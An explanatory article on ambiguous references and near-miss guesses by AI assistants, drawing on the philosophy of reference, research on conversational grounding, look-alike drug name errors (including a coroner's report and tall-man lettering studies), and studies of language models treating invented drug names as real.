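# When an AI assistant should ask which one you mean: ambiguous references and dangerous near-miss guesses

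## Ambiguous references and near-miss guesses

An ambiguous reference is a word or phrase that could refer to more than one person or thing in context. People use ambiguous references all the time, usually without trouble, because the listener knows the background or asks. AI assistants receive the same kind of references, often with less background, and they increasingly act for their users as well as answer questions. An assistant that picks the wrong person, drug or file can do harm, and the mistake is hardest to catch when the wrong choice closely resembles the right one.

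Suppose a user asks an assistant how much hydralazine to take for itching at night. Hydralazine lowers blood pressure. Doctors prescribe hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, for itching, and the two names differ in three of their eleven letters. The user has probably confused the names, but may actually have a bottle of hydralazine and be wrong about what it does.

Suppose a user tells an assistant with access to their mail to "email Alex about the launch", and their contacts include two people called Alex. Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026) open *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* with this request. They point out that the assistant could also choose the wrong project, if "the launch" fits two, or put the message in the wrong thread.

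The referent is the particular person, drug, file or other thing the user has in mind. A candidate is anything the user's words could plausibly refer to in the situation. A near-miss guess is a wrong choice of referent that closely resembles the right one in name, form or context, such as another person named Alex. In safety reports, however, "near miss" often means an error that someone caught before it did harm, for which "intercepted error" is a clearer name.

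Suresh Babu and Indukuri define ambiguity in terms of a mention *m* (the word "Alex") and a state *S* of the environment (the current contacts, files and calendar). The candidate set C(*m*, *S*) contains every entity that remains plausible once the system has applied the context it has, and the mention is ambiguous when |C(*m*, *S*)| > 1. Two Alexes in the contacts make "Alex" ambiguous, unless only one of them is connected to the launch. The set needs to include everything the user could have meant, which is sometimes more than what the words name. If the system admits only exact matches of the name, "hydralazine" has a single candidate, so the mention doesn't count as ambiguous and the person with the itch gets instructions for a blood-pressure drug.

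### Four situations that need different handling

In the simplest situation, the user has made no mistake, but their words fit several real candidates, as with the two Alexes. Sometimes the calendar or the earlier conversation shows which one they mean, and if it doesn't, only the user can clarify.

A user may also use the wrong name for what they meant, as the person with the itch probably did. The words then exactly match the wrong thing. People handle this smoothly when they know the subject. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) quotes a recorded conversation in which a speaker mentions "a man called Annegra" in a questioning tone, and the listener replies "Yeah, Allegra", confirming the person and correcting the name. An assistant can do something similar when a name doesn't match the stated purpose, as long as it treats the mismatch as evidence of a slip, not proof.

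Some names match nothing. No medicine is called "hydralyzine", for example. The spelling is one letter away from hydralazine and two from hydroxyzine, but that is a poor reason to answer about hydralazine. The user may not be asking about a real drug, since they may have seen the name in a novel or a fraudulent advertisement. Silently correcting the spelling assumes both that the drug exists and that it is the one with the closest name.

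Finally, the referent can be clear while a detail is missing. A parent who asks how much hydroxyzine to give a child has named the drug exactly, but the assistant still needs the child's age and weight. Studies of ambiguity often count such questions together with ambiguous names. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, list "Who is Ben Stone?", a name that several unrelated characters share, in the same table as "Who was the president?", which lacks a year. That grouping makes sense for measuring how often questions are underspecified, but an assistant needs to tell the two kinds apart to know whether to ask which person or thing the user means or to ask for a missing detail, such as the year.

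### Why the standard is what the speaker meant

One could defend the assistant that explains hydralazine to the person with the itch, because the user typed "hydralazine" and got an accurate account of it. Whether that answer is correct depends on a distinction that philosophers of language have worked on since the 1960s.

Donnellan argued in *Reference and Definite Descriptions* (1966) that a phrase of the form "the so-and-so" has two uses. A speaker who uses it attributively wants to say something about whoever or whatever fits the description. A speaker who uses it referentially has a particular person or thing in mind and uses the phrase to point it out. For example, someone at a party sees an interesting-looking man with a martini glass and asks, "Who is the man drinking a martini?" Even if the glass holds water, the question is about that man, and another guest can answer it. In a second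 case, the chairman of the local Teetotalers Union asks the same question after hearing that a man is drinking a martini at the union's annual party. The chairman has nobody particular in mind, so if no one there is drinking a martini, the question has no straightforward answer.

Donnellan extends this to orders. Suppose someone says "Bring me the book on the table", and there is no book on the table but there is one beside it. It makes sense to bring that book and ask whether it was the one meant. But if the speaker gives the same order after learning that somebody put a book on a prized antique table, a book from beside the table would be wrong, because the speaker had no particular book in mind. An office assistant told to "email the head of legal" a week after that job changed hands faces the same problem, since the user may mean the person they have always dealt with or whoever now holds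 the post.

Kripke (1977), in *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference*, replied to Donnellan and supplied the terms that most philosophers now use. The semantic referent is what the words pick out by the conventions of the language. The speaker's referent is what the speaker wants to talk about on this occasion and believes the words pick out. The distinction applies to names as well as descriptions. In Kripke's example, two people see Smith in the distance and take him for Jones. One asks what Jones is doing, and the other answers that he is raking the leaves. "Jones" is not Smith's name, yet in a plain sense they are talking about Smith. Kripke wanted to show that such cases don't change what the words mean, against Donnellan's suggestion that a speaker can say something true with a description that doesn't fit. An assistant doesn't need to settle that dispute, because both philosophers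 accept that a speaker can have one thing in mind and use words that fit another.

Leth (2020), in *Speaker's Referent and Semantic Referent in Interpretive Interaction*, argues that listeners in conversation want the speaker's referent, and care about the conventional meaning of the words only as the best clue to it. Leth discusses an opposing remark by the philosopher Sainsbury. If Jones is holding a martini glass of water while Smith, elsewhere at the party, has a real martini, nobody could fault a listener who took "the man drinking martini" to be Smith. Leth agrees that the listener was justified, but argues that once the speaker explains that she meant Jones, insisting on Smith serves no purpose in the conversation. This seems right for assistants too, and it matters more for them, because a justified mistake about a medicine does the same damage as a careless one, even if the user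 entered the wrong word.

Even after an assistant identifies which drug the user means, it may still need to correct a mistaken belief. If the user is reading "hydralazine" off a bottle, they do mean hydralazine, and the assistant should explain that it doesn't treat itching. If the user typed the same sentence but meant a different drug, the assistant should correct the name instead.

Nobody can inspect an intention directly. Smit (2018), in *Speaker’s reference, semantic reference and public reference*, adds a third notion, the public referent, which is the object the speaker seems to have in mind, judging by the cues available to everyone at the time. An assistant can only work from such cues. If the user has written to Alex in marketing about the launch every day this week, the cues favour that Alex, but today the user may mean the Alex in legal. Reading context carefully makes wrong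 guesses rarer, but those that remain can look entirely reasonable to the assistant.

### Reference as joint work

People deal with this problem by checking. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) set out to replace what they called the literary model, in which a speaker chooses a phrase and the listener decodes it alone, as a reader would. In their account, the speaker presents a phrase and the listener has to accept it before the conversation moves on. The listener can accept it with a "yes" or a nod, but most often simply carries on. A listener who can't accept "the dog that just barked" can object in several ways. "What?" means that the words didn't come through, "That's a toy, not a dog" rejects the description, and "Which one?" means that the description fits more than one thing.

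They tested the account on eight pairs of Stanford students. A screen separated the partners, who had the same twelve abstract figures on cards, and one student described the figures so that the other could lay out the cards in the right order. Each pair did this six times, with a new order each time. In the first round the describing student needed an average of 41 words and 3.7 turns per figure, and by the sixth about 8 words and a single turn. By then, "A person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" had become "the ice skater". The listening student asked for more description on 36% of placements in the first round, 12% in the second and no more than 8% in any later one. Only 2% of placements were wrong.

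So the partners asked questions early, while they had no agreed names for things, and then largely stopped. The setting favored this pattern, since each pair discussed the same dozen cards repeatedly for about 25 minutes. Someone who asks an assistant a single question gets none of that practice, and an assistant with no memory between conversations starts over each time.

Grounding is Clark and Brennan's term for how people establish that they have understood each other. They argue that people aim for understanding "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", so how much they check should depend on the conversation's purpose. In a set of British directory-enquiry calls, customers repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70% of the time, whereas people rarely repeat gossip back to the speaker. In another recorded exchange, a speaker gives an address as forty-nine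 Skipton Place, the listener repeats "Forty-one", and the speaker corrects him. The mistake came to light only because the listener said aloud what he had heard.

Checking takes effort, and Clark and Brennan propose that partners try to keep their combined effort low. A rough reference followed by a quick check often takes less effort than a perfect reference. The effort of checking depends on the medium: asking "which one?" takes a second in speech, but changing turns takes more effort in writing, and people try to fit more into each turn. This gives a chat assistant some reason to put an answer and a check in the same reply.

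The same account explains why a near-miss guess is more dangerous than a wild one. According to Clark and Brennan, one of the most common signs of understanding is a relevant next turn, such as an answer that fits the question. In their comic example of a failure, Miss Dimple asks Chico where she can get a hold of him, and he replies that he is very ticklish. The reply is absurd, so she notices at once and rephrases. A near-miss guess is harder to notice because the reply seems to fit. The user who meant hydroxyzine asks for a dose and receives one for a different drug that also comes in 10, 25 and 50 milligram tablets. Similarly, the assistant that wrote to the wrong Alex found a valid address and got no error message. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs observe that carrying on shows only that a listener believes she has understood. When the user and assistant both carry on, each has taken the other's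 behaviour as confirmation.

Candidates that look alike cause trouble when choosing one over another has very different consequences. Two drafts that differ by a comma are easy to confuse, but it rarely matters which one the assistant sends.

### What an assistant can do

Faced with an uncertain reference, an assistant has five options.

- Guess silently. It picks a candidate and answers or acts without mentioning that there were others. This is the cheapest option when the guess is right and gives the user the least chance to notice when it is wrong.
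- Guess and state the assumption. It answers about hydroxyzine, says so, and adds that hydralazine is a different drug. The user can correct the choice, but has to read the sentence and has to do so in time. After an email has gone out, the same sentence is only a report.
- Answer for every candidate. With two or three candidates and short answers this can spare everyone a turn. It rarely carries over to actions, since emailing both Alexes guarantees one wrong recipient.
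- Ask. A clarifying question is one whose answer tells the assistant which candidate the user means ("Alex in marketing or Alex in legal?"). A confirmation checks a choice the assistant has already made ("Send this to Alex in legal?"). Either can turn into over-asking, which means asking when context had already settled the referent or when the answer would change nothing.
- Decline. The technical word is abstention: the assistant withholds the answer or the action while the uncertainty is too high, ideally explaining what it would need to know.

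The best option depends on how likely each candidate is and how much harm a mistake would do, but language models have tended to answer without asking regardless. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, give the example of someone who enters a room full of jackets and asks "What size is that jacket?" A person would ask which jacket, but language models tend to pick one and answer. Su and Cardie gave ten models 1,000 trivia questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. The models nearly always answered directly, and even the models that asked most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. When asked outright whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised the ambiguous ones fairly well, often 60 to 80% of the time, though they also called many clear questions ambiguous. The 5% is weak evidence about how a current assistant would treat a question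 about medicines, because the models were of the GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 generation, well behind current ones, and a wrong guess about a trivia question hurts nobody.

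## Why similar drug names are confused

Look-alike, sound-alike (LASA) drug names are similar enough in writing or speech that people mistake one for another. Organisations have circulated lists of them since the 1970s, and current lists include hydralazine and hydroxyzine. Lambert, Schroeder and Galanter, in *Does Tall Man lettering prevent drug name confusion errors?*, put wrong-drug errors at about one per thousand prescriptions, both in hospitals and outside them. Americans fill about four billion outpatient prescriptions a year, so that rate means millions of wrong drugs. Researchers attribute most of these errors to similar names. Most of the errors do little harm, but a few are fatal.

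### A newborn and a drop-down menu

Sidra Aliabase was three weeks old when she died at Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London on 10 May 2024. She was born almost thirteen weeks early and had undiagnosed long QT syndrome, an inherited heart rhythm disorder. In the coroner's report, *Sidra Aliabase*, Wilcox (2026) found that a doctor had prescribed sodium acid phosphate instead of sodium chloride, at about five times the recommended dose for a baby of her size. The doctor told the court that they had chosen the wrong drug from a drop-down menu. Excess phosphate binds calcium in the blood, and the lack of calcium slowed her heart.

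Several people could have caught the error. Blood tests showed low calcium from about 02:00 on 9 May, but no clinician recognised it until after 18:00. The night team attributed Sidra's slow heartbeat to a change in how she was receiving opiates. The pharmacist noticed the wrong prescription at about 11:30, reached the doctor at about 14:30 and suggested that sodium chloride had been the right drug. By then Sidra had received four doses of phosphate, and the doctor lowered the dose instead of stopping it. Premature babies sometimes need extra phosphate, so the order may not have looked absurd to the people who read it. Wilcox concluded that the death was an accident "contributed to by neglect".

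The two drug names share a first word, so they appear near each other in any alphabetical list, even though "chloride" and "acid phosphate" neither look nor sound alike. Wilcox named drop-down menus as a continuing concern. Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Trust's *Inquest touching the death of Sidra Ibrahim (Sidra Aliabase)* (2026), the hospital's reply, describes a search box that offers possible drugs as soon as the doctor starts typing and removes some with each further letter. The hospital has told staff to type more letters before choosing, and has asked Oracle, which supplies the software, whether it can reduce the risk.

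### Reading, hearing, remembering and picking

People rarely check every letter of a long word they think they know. Vinblastine and vincristine, two cancer drugs, begin and end with the same letters, so a hurried reader can mistake one for the other. Bad handwriting used to make this much worse. Bryony Dean Franklin, a professor of medication safety, explains in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Are electronic prescribing systems increasing the risk of 'look-alike sound-alike' medication errors?* that in mix-ups with paper prescriptions, the doctor usually had the right drug in mind and a nurse or pharmacist misread it. With electronic prescribing, she thinks the error is more likely to happen when the doctor picks from the menu, in which case nurses and pharmacists see a legible but wrong name.

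Lambert, Dickey and colleagues (2010), in *Listen Carefully*, played spoken drug names to pharmacists, family doctors, nurses and lay people. According to the project's final report, *Auditory Perception of Drug Names*, each listener heard 197 names, filtered to sound like a telephone line, over the babble of twenty voices, and repeated each name aloud. The task was deliberately hard, and pharmacists got 39% right, doctors 34% and nurses 29%. The doctors' accuracy rose from 16% in the worst noise to 50% in the mildest, and everyone did better with names they knew well. Clinicians were less likely to identify a name correctly when many other names were similar to it, especially if those names were commonly prescribed.

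Most of the wrong responses were garbled versions of the name, but in about a tenth of all responses the doctors named a different real drug. Where the researchers knew how often both drugs were prescribed, the doctors' substitutions went to the more common one 91% of the time. When one drug was more than about a thousand times as common as the other, nearly all the substitutions went to the common one. A listener who half-hears a name fills in the rest from experience, which is a sensible way to guess but goes wrong whenever the speaker means the rare drug. Julia Scott, a hospital pharmacist interviewed by The Pharmaceutical Journal, expects such errors to return with AI scribes, which listen to consultations and write the notes. She gives the example of a scribe that hears "penicillin" as "penicillamine".

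People can also recall the wrong name without mishearing or misreading anything, as the user who asked about hydralazine for itching probably did. *Drug Name Recall*, a study of how practitioners remember drug names, starts from the psychologist James Reason's view that similarity and frequency are basic mechanisms of human error. Memory slips are hard to detect because the person spells the wrong name correctly and says it with confidence.

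Picking from a list adds another hazard, since the right name and the wrong one may be a few millimetres apart. Lambert, Abrams and colleagues (2017), in *TOP-MEDS CERT*, describe how cyclosporine and cycloserine appeared next to each other on the ordering screen at the University of Illinois hospital. Cyclosporine suppresses the immune system, for example after a transplant, and cycloserine is an antibiotic for tuberculosis. The researchers reviewed all 16 orders for cycloserine between mid-2008 and the end of 2014 and found that 11 were mistakes for cyclosporine. Ten of the 11 only recorded a drug that the patient was supposedly already taking, but the other led to a prescription, and that patient received cycloserine for four months.

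Here doctors mistakenly ordered the rare drug, the reverse of the pattern in the hearing experiments. The hospital ordered cyclosporine roughly 1,100 times as often as cycloserine, so the 11 errors came to well under one per thousand cyclosporine orders. But they made up more than two-thirds of the orders for cycloserine. The overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular unusual choice should be checked.

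Sometimes the list doesn't contain the right option, so reading it carefully doesn't help. In November 2025 a national alert warned that NHS staff were recording penicillin allergies as allergies to penicillamine, a treatment for conditions such as rheumatoid arthritis. The Pharmaceutical Journal explains that some allergy screens list individual drugs but not drug groups, so typing "penicill" brings up only penicillamine. A patient whose record contains this mistake may later be given penicillin and risk a fatal allergic reaction.

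### How similarity is measured

The simplest measures count shared letters, or the number of letters one would have to change to turn one name into the other. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses software called POCA, for Phonetic and Orthographic Computer Analysis, which compares sound as well as spelling. Karet (2023), in *Linguistic Analysis of Generic-Generic Drug Name Pairs Prone to Wrong-Drug Errors*, explains the scoring. POCA gives each pair of names an orthographic score for how alike they are in writing and a phonetic score for how alike they are in speech. Both run from 0, for no similarity, to 100, for an exact match. The combined score is the average of the two:

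combined = (orthographic + phonetic) / 2

The FDA treats a combined score of 70 or more as high similarity, a score from 55 to just under 70 as moderate and anything below 55 as low. Karet works for the United States Adopted Names programme, which chooses generic names for new drugs in America. The programme looks for a possible conflict at 70 and usually rejects a proposed name at 80.

Karet ran POCA on 95 pairs of generic names that the FDA and the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American safety organisation, had listed because of wrong-drug errors. The mean combined score was 69.5, just below the high-similarity threshold of 70. The names were more alike in spelling (mean 75.1) than in sound (63.9). Although 94% of the pairs scored at least 55, only 48% reached 70, so the software would not rate about half of these known error-prone pairs as highly similar. Some of the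 highest and lowest scores are listed below, with each drug's use.

| Pair | Combined score | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| hydroxyprogesterone / medroxyprogesterone | 90 | both are hormones |
| cycloserine / cyclosporine | 88 | tuberculosis; immune suppression |
| saxagliptin / sitagliptin | 85 | both treat type 2 diabetes |
| morphine / hydromorphone | 56 | both are strong opioids for pain |
| olanzapine / quetiapine | 54 | both are antipsychotics |
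| alprazolam / clonazepam | 50 | both are sedatives of one family |
| metformin / metronidazole | 46 | type 2 diabetes; infections |

People keep confusing morphine and hydromorphone, sometimes fatally, despite efforts to distinguish them. Their similarity score of 56 is partly an effect of averaging. They score 76 in writing, because one name contains most of the other, but only 36 in speech, so the average understates the risk for someone reading a label. Using the higher of the two scores would be more cautious. Karet suggests looking for causes other than the names when a pair scores low, and the drugs' uses are an obvious place to start. Thirteen of the 95 pairs scored 60 or less, and in eight of those the two drugs treat the same kind of problem. Two opioids, for example, are likely to be mentioned in the same wards, for the same patients, and in similar sentences.

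Karet then searched for each name's neighbours among all marketed drugs. The names had an average of 11.2 neighbours with a score of 70 or more, and dopamine had 52. The naming programme typically rejects a new name with 11 or more, but most of these names are old, and all of them date from before 2018, when the programme began using POCA. For 72% of the names, the software found at least one marketed name that was closer than the partner on the safety lists. If similarity alone drove confusion, we would expect the closest neighbour to be the listed partner far more often. Some of the closer names may belong to rarely prescribed drugs, which would fit the hearing experiments' findings about common and rare names.

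Karet scored pairs that were already notorious and had no comparison group of pairs that nobody confuses, so we can't tell from the results how much a high score raises the odds of an error. Evidence from pharmacists and nurses is mixed. In *Differences in recognition of similar medication names between pharmacists and nurses*, pharmacists' error rate was 9.2% where the names were similar and 11.8% where they weren't, not a significant difference. Nurses' error rates were 20.9% and 8.8%, as one would expect if similar names mislead, but that comparison rests on only 15 errors and was only marginally significant.

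Researchers can test how often people confuse drug names instead of comparing the names' spellings. Lambert, Schroeder and colleagues (2025), in *Psycholinguistic tests predict real-world drug name confusion error rates*, gave 19 pharmacists and 18 pharmacy technicians 77 drug names under conditions that made each name hard to see, hear or remember. The participants typed the name they thought they had perceived and then chose it from a menu. Each name's error rate in the tests had a correlation of 0.50 with its error rate in a national pharmacy chain, so the tests accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the chain's error rates between names.

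That is useful for a regulator deciding whether to allow a name, because the tests are cheap and can be run before any patient is harmed. But they leave about three-quarters of the variation unexplained. An earlier study from the same research programme, with 80 participants, was better at predicting errors between particular pairs of names, accounting for 37% of the variation in one pharmacy chain and 45% in another. Predicting the total for a single name is arguably harder, since a name like hydroxyzine can be confused with hydralazine, hydrochlorothiazide and Thorazine. The real-world figures are also imperfect, because they depend on somebody noticing and reporting the error. Franklin estimates that only about one in a hundred hospital prescribing errors ends up in an incident report.

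### Names that are meant to resemble each other

Some of the similarity is deliberate. Generic names contain a stem, usually at the end, that shows what kind of drug it is. Sitagliptin and saxagliptin share "-gliptin", which marks a family of diabetes drugs, and dozens of cancer drugs end in "-tinib". A nurse unfamiliar with a particular "-tinib" still knows roughly what it does, and can notice that it looks wrong on the chart of a patient with a chest infection. Bryan, Aronson and colleagues examined 7,987 international drug names and the stem system in *Patient Safety in Medication Nomenclature* (2015), and found that the naming process itself creates potential for confusion.

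Drugs in the same family share a stem, so their names have several letters in common. Namers have to tell them apart with the remaining letters, and the families keep growing. The FDA approved an average of 43 new drugs a year from 2013 to 2022, according to MDedge's *Drug name confusion*. Karet's programme normally allows one or two existing names that score between 70 and 80 against a proposed one, but it allows several in a crowded family such as the "-tinib" drugs. A mix-up within a family is also harder to spot, because the wrong drug suits the diagnosis about as well as the right one.

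Stems are only part of the explanation, because just 31% of the pairs that Karet studied shared one. The others, such as hydralazine and hydroxyzine, have similar names, but the similarity conveys no information about the drugs.

### Capital letters

The best-known attempt to distinguish similar names is tall-man lettering, which capitalizes the parts that differ, as in hydrALAZINE and hydrOXYzine. The FDA and ISMP recommend it for listed pairs, and hospitals and software suppliers have widely adopted it.

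Tall-man lettering, which capitalizes the letters that differ between similar names, usually helps a little in the laboratory. *A systematic literature review on strategies to avoid look-alike errors of labels* (Larmené-Beld, Alting and Taxis, 2018) found that participants made fewer errors with it in six of the seven experiments that compared error rates. In one of them, 127 health professionals saw a drug name and then looked for it among five others. When the five included its look-alike but not the name itself, they made errors 4.3% of the time with ordinary lettering and 3.1% with tall-man lettering. When the name was there, the lettering made almost no difference. In another experiment, 40 pharmacy students judged whether two names were the same. Their error rate was 9.8% in lower case, 4.5% with tall-man lettering, and 3.3% when the differing letters were simply printed in bold. Any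 device that draws the eye to the difference may work as well as capitals.

Bryan, Aronson and colleagues, in *A systematic literature review of LASA error interventions*, applied stricter criteria and accepted only six studies, all done in laboratories. They call tall-man lettering "marginally effective" and suspect a "quasi-placebo effect", in which readers benefit more if they know what the capitals are for. But in one result they reviewed, capitals combined with bold type lowered accuracy from 96.6% to 87.2% when practising nurses had to recognise names from memory.

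The largest test of tall-man lettering outside the laboratory found no benefit. It covered about 1.68 million stays at 42 American children's hospitals over nine years. According to *Tall Man lettering and potential prescription errors*, a summary on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, the researchers chose 12 possible mix-ups in advance and checked whether they became less frequent after the lettering came in. The mix-ups were rare to begin with and did not decline.

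This is weaker evidence against the capitals than the size of the study suggests. Larmené-Beld and her co-authors point out that nobody knew which hospitals had adopted the lettering, when, or for which names. If many hadn't adopted it, the study compared two periods of ordinary lettering at those hospitals. In a reply to the study, Lambert, Schroeder and Galanter praised the attempt to measure real errors but judged the evidence incomplete and conflicting, and called for a definitive trial. They also acknowledged that no evidence from clinical practice showed that the lettering prevents errors.

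Tall-man lettering is cheap and probably helps somewhat when someone is comparing two similar names. It can't help someone who mishears a name over the telephone. It is also unlikely to help someone who mistakenly has hydralazine in mind, since writing it as hydrALAZINE on the screen only makes the wrong name easier to find.

### Five letters and a purpose

ISMP (2024) lists hundreds of pairs of drug names that get confused, along with safeguards that organisations can use. It suggests changing how the names look and putting both the brand and generic names on prescriptions and labels, so that a reader who misreads one may still identify the drug from the other. It also suggests that software require at least the first five letters of a name in a search, and that prescriptions state what the drug is for.

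The five-letter rule keeps similar names out of the same search results. Hydralazine and hydroxyzine share their first four letters, so a search for "hydr" returns both, while "hydra" excludes hydroxyzine. Scott gives The Pharmaceutical Journal a similar example with gabapentin and pregabalin. In some search boxes, which match letters anywhere in the name, "gaba" finds both drugs and "gabap" finds only gabapentin. The pairs listed in Karet's study shared an average of 2.5 opening letters, so five letters should separate most of them.

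Some drug names need more letters to tell them apart. Cycloserine and cyclosporine share their first six letters, and penicillin and penicillamine their first eight. A doctor who types the six letters of "sodium" could still see both sodium chloride and sodium acid phosphate. A fixed minimum is easy to build, but a system that required more letters until only one likely drug remained would suit these names better. Scott warns that any such requirement must be weighed against usability, and staff who must type long names all day may well look for a way round it.

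Typing more letters also doesn't help when the person has the wrong name in mind. Stating the drug's purpose can catch this mistake, because it gives the reader a clue that doesn't depend on the name. A pharmacist who reads "hydralazine for itching" can spot the error, since hydralazine treats high blood pressure and hydroxyzine treats itching. Software can make the same comparison. *Indication Alerts Intercept Drug Name Confusion Errors* describes alerts that appear when a doctor orders a drug with no matching diagnosis on record. The purpose helps least when both drugs treat the same thing. "For pain" doesn't show whether the doctor meant morphine or hydromorphone, so a pharmacist who doubts the name has to ask.

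## How language models read similar, misspelled and invented names

A language model can continue a sentence about a drug whether or not the drug exists. A pharmacy database returns nothing when someone types a name it doesn't contain, but a language model on its own has no lookup that can fail in this way. It splits all text, including unfamiliar drug names, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the numbers through layers that combine each token with the text before it.

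This makes models tolerant of typing errors. In "Can I drink milk with amoxicilin?", the remaining letters and the rest of the question point to amoxicillin, so the missing "l" hardly matters. But a model that can identify a drug from most of its name can also match the name to the wrong drug, and the answer will read just as smoothly. *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025) reports a related problem in which models tend to infer a Chinese medicine's ingredients from its name.

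### Real endings on invented drugs

In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model infers from a drug family's ending alone, such as the "-cillin" of the penicillins. They took 653 real drugs from an American Medical Association list and invented two names for each. For ampicillin, these were "dimicillin", which joins an invented opening to the real ending, and "dimiglimto", a nonsense control that joins the same opening to an invented ending. They searched Google to check that no medicine already had the fake drug names.

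They gave these names to ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and three models adapted for medicine. In a multiple-choice test, the model had to choose a definition of dimicillin. The options were the definition implied by the name's ending, the definitions of two unrelated drugs, and "non-existent drug". In an open-ended test, the model answered a question such as whether dimicillin is effective for a particular infection. Another model then judged whether the answer treated dimicillin as a real medicine. Its judgments matched those of human annotators in 92% of 300 cases.

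In both tests, the models were more likely to accept the fake drugs than the nonsense controls. The effect was stronger in larger models in the multiple-choice test, probably because they had learned the endings better. In the open-ended test, two of the medical models, Meditron3 and HuatuoGPT, accepted the most fake drugs, and often accepted the nonsense controls too. Even "tablecillin", made from an everyday word, could pass as a medicine. Models asked to reason before answering rejected more fake drugs, but also slightly more real ones.

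A pharmacologist would also guess that dimicillin is an antibiotic. That is a reasonable inference about what the name would mean if the drug existed. The mistake is to then discuss how well it treats an infection, as if somebody had made and tested it.

### Separating the ending from the whole name

A model's correct answer about ampicillin could rely on information about that drug or just on the ending "-cillin". To separate the two, Mo and colleagues compared four versions of each name. Drug namers call the shared ending the stem, but the researchers use "stem" for the rest of the name, so "opening" is clearer for that part. In the notation below, R marks a real part and N an invented one, with the opening first. *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct definition or, in the open-ended test, to answering "yes".

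total = p(RR) − p(NN)

ending score = [p(NR) − p(NN)] / total

opening score = [p(RN) − p(NN)] / total

whole-name score = [p(RR) − p(NR) − p(RN) + p(NN)] / total

Suppose a model gives the correct definition a probability of 0.90 for a drug's real name, 0.70 when only the ending is real, 0.20 when only the opening is real, and 0.10 when neither is. The full name raises the probability by 0.80, and the ending alone raises it by 0.60, so the ending score is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. The opening and whole-name scores are each 0.10 / 0.80 = 0.125, and the three scores always add up to 1. If the probability for the real ending alone were 0.15 instead of 0.70, the whole-name score would rise to about 0.81, because the model would need both parts to recognise the drug.

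The researchers averaged each score over ten invented variants and assigned the drug to the group with the highest score if that score led by at least 0.1. Where the total wasn't reliably above 0.1, they recorded no signal, meaning the model treated the real name much like nonsense. The method needs access to a model's probabilities, so they applied it to three open models with about seven billion parameters each. The table shows how many of the 653 drugs fell into each group.

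| Model and test | Mainly ending | Mainly whole name | No signal | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, multiple choice | 120 | 115 | 384 | 34 |
| OLMo 3, open-ended | 80 | 172 | 334 | 67 |
| Qwen2.5, multiple choice | 206 | 157 | 250 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5, open-ended | 110 | 187 | 258 | 98 |
| Meditron3, multiple choice | 204 | 152 | 242 | 55 |
| Meditron3, open-ended | 39 | 97 | 474 | 43 |

All three models relied on the ending more often in the multiple-choice test, where knowing the drug's family is usually enough. The whole name mattered more when the question was whether a drug suits a particular condition, because that depends more on the individual drug. The large "no signal" groups are partly due to the models' small size. Another cause of Meditron's 474 is that it accepted nearly any name in the open-ended test.

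OLMo's developers publish its training text, so the researchers could count how often each drug appears in it. Common drugs tended to have higher whole-name scores, and in the multiple-choice test rare drugs tended to have higher ending scores. These correlations were weak (about 0.2 in size), but they suggest that a model is more likely to rely on the ending a drug's name shares with related drugs when it has read little about that drug, which is also when a user is least likely to spot a mistake.

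The researchers also looked for the effect inside the models. They ran OLMo on a nonsense name, replaced its internal numbers at one point with those from a name with a real ending, and checked whether the model became more likely to choose the drug definition. The replacement worked best at the last piece of the drug name in roughly layers 2 to 10 of 32, and at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, in later layers. Adjusting the numbers along a single learned direction in layer 8 changed the model's answer to "non-existent" for 84% of the fake drugs it had strongly accepted. A developer might use this signal to detect when a model is relying on a name's ending, but nobody has shown that this works in a large current model.

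### Mixing up drugs from the same family

A shared ending can also lead a model to give one real drug the properties of another. Mo and colleagues asked OLMo whether antazoline treats allergic conjunctivitis, an eye allergy. Antazoline is an antihistamine, but OLMo described it as a drug that narrows blood vessels, as naphazoline does. It advised against relying on antazoline for the allergy and warned about high blood pressure. Antazoline's ending score was 2.27. A score above 1 means OLMo was more inclined to say "yes" to invented names with that ending than to antazoline. The ending may not be the only cause, since some eye drops contain both drugs and OLMo may have learned about them together.

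OLMo made a similar mistake with seliciclib, an experimental cancer drug, crediting it with large breast-cancer trials of other "-ciclib" drugs. It correctly described minocycline and zolpidem, which both had high whole-name scores. These are four chosen examples from one small model, so they show how the confusion happens but not how often.

The researchers then checked 70 answers in which various models treated a fake drug as real. In 22, every claim was true of some real drug. Another 33 mixed such claims with fabricated ones, and 15 contained only fabrications. The models often presented the fake drug as another name for a real one and then described the real one. Someone who looked up the claims would find many of them confirmed, even though the drug they asked about didn't exist.

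Models seldom disclosed that they were relying on the ending. The researchers took 70 real drugs that each of the three open models seemed to identify by their endings, and asked the models to explain their multiple-choice answers. The models chose the correct definition 172 times but mentioned the ending in only 7 of those answers. For the fake versions, they chose the definition implied by the ending 109 times and mentioned the ending 22 times. OLMo accounted for 12 of those 22 mentions, even though it chose the implied definition for only 26 of the 70 fake drugs, so how often models mention the ending varies between them.

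When the three models treated a fake drug as real, they hedged slightly less often than they did about real drugs. Gemini 3 Flash expressed uncertainty in 1.8% of these answers, compared with 5.0% for real drugs, OLMo in 27.1% compared with 28.3%, and Meditron in 33.6% compared with 41.9%. A user who took a confident tone as a sign of knowledge would therefore be misled.

### Pokémon in the medication list

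Context can make an invented name look real even if it lacks a familiar ending. *Drug or Pokémon?* (Henry, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examined whether language models could recognise fabricated medicines. According to Mo and colleagues' summary, models mistook Pokémon names in medication lists for real drugs. Pokémon names don't follow the rules for naming drugs, so the list probably contributed to the error by making them look like medicines.

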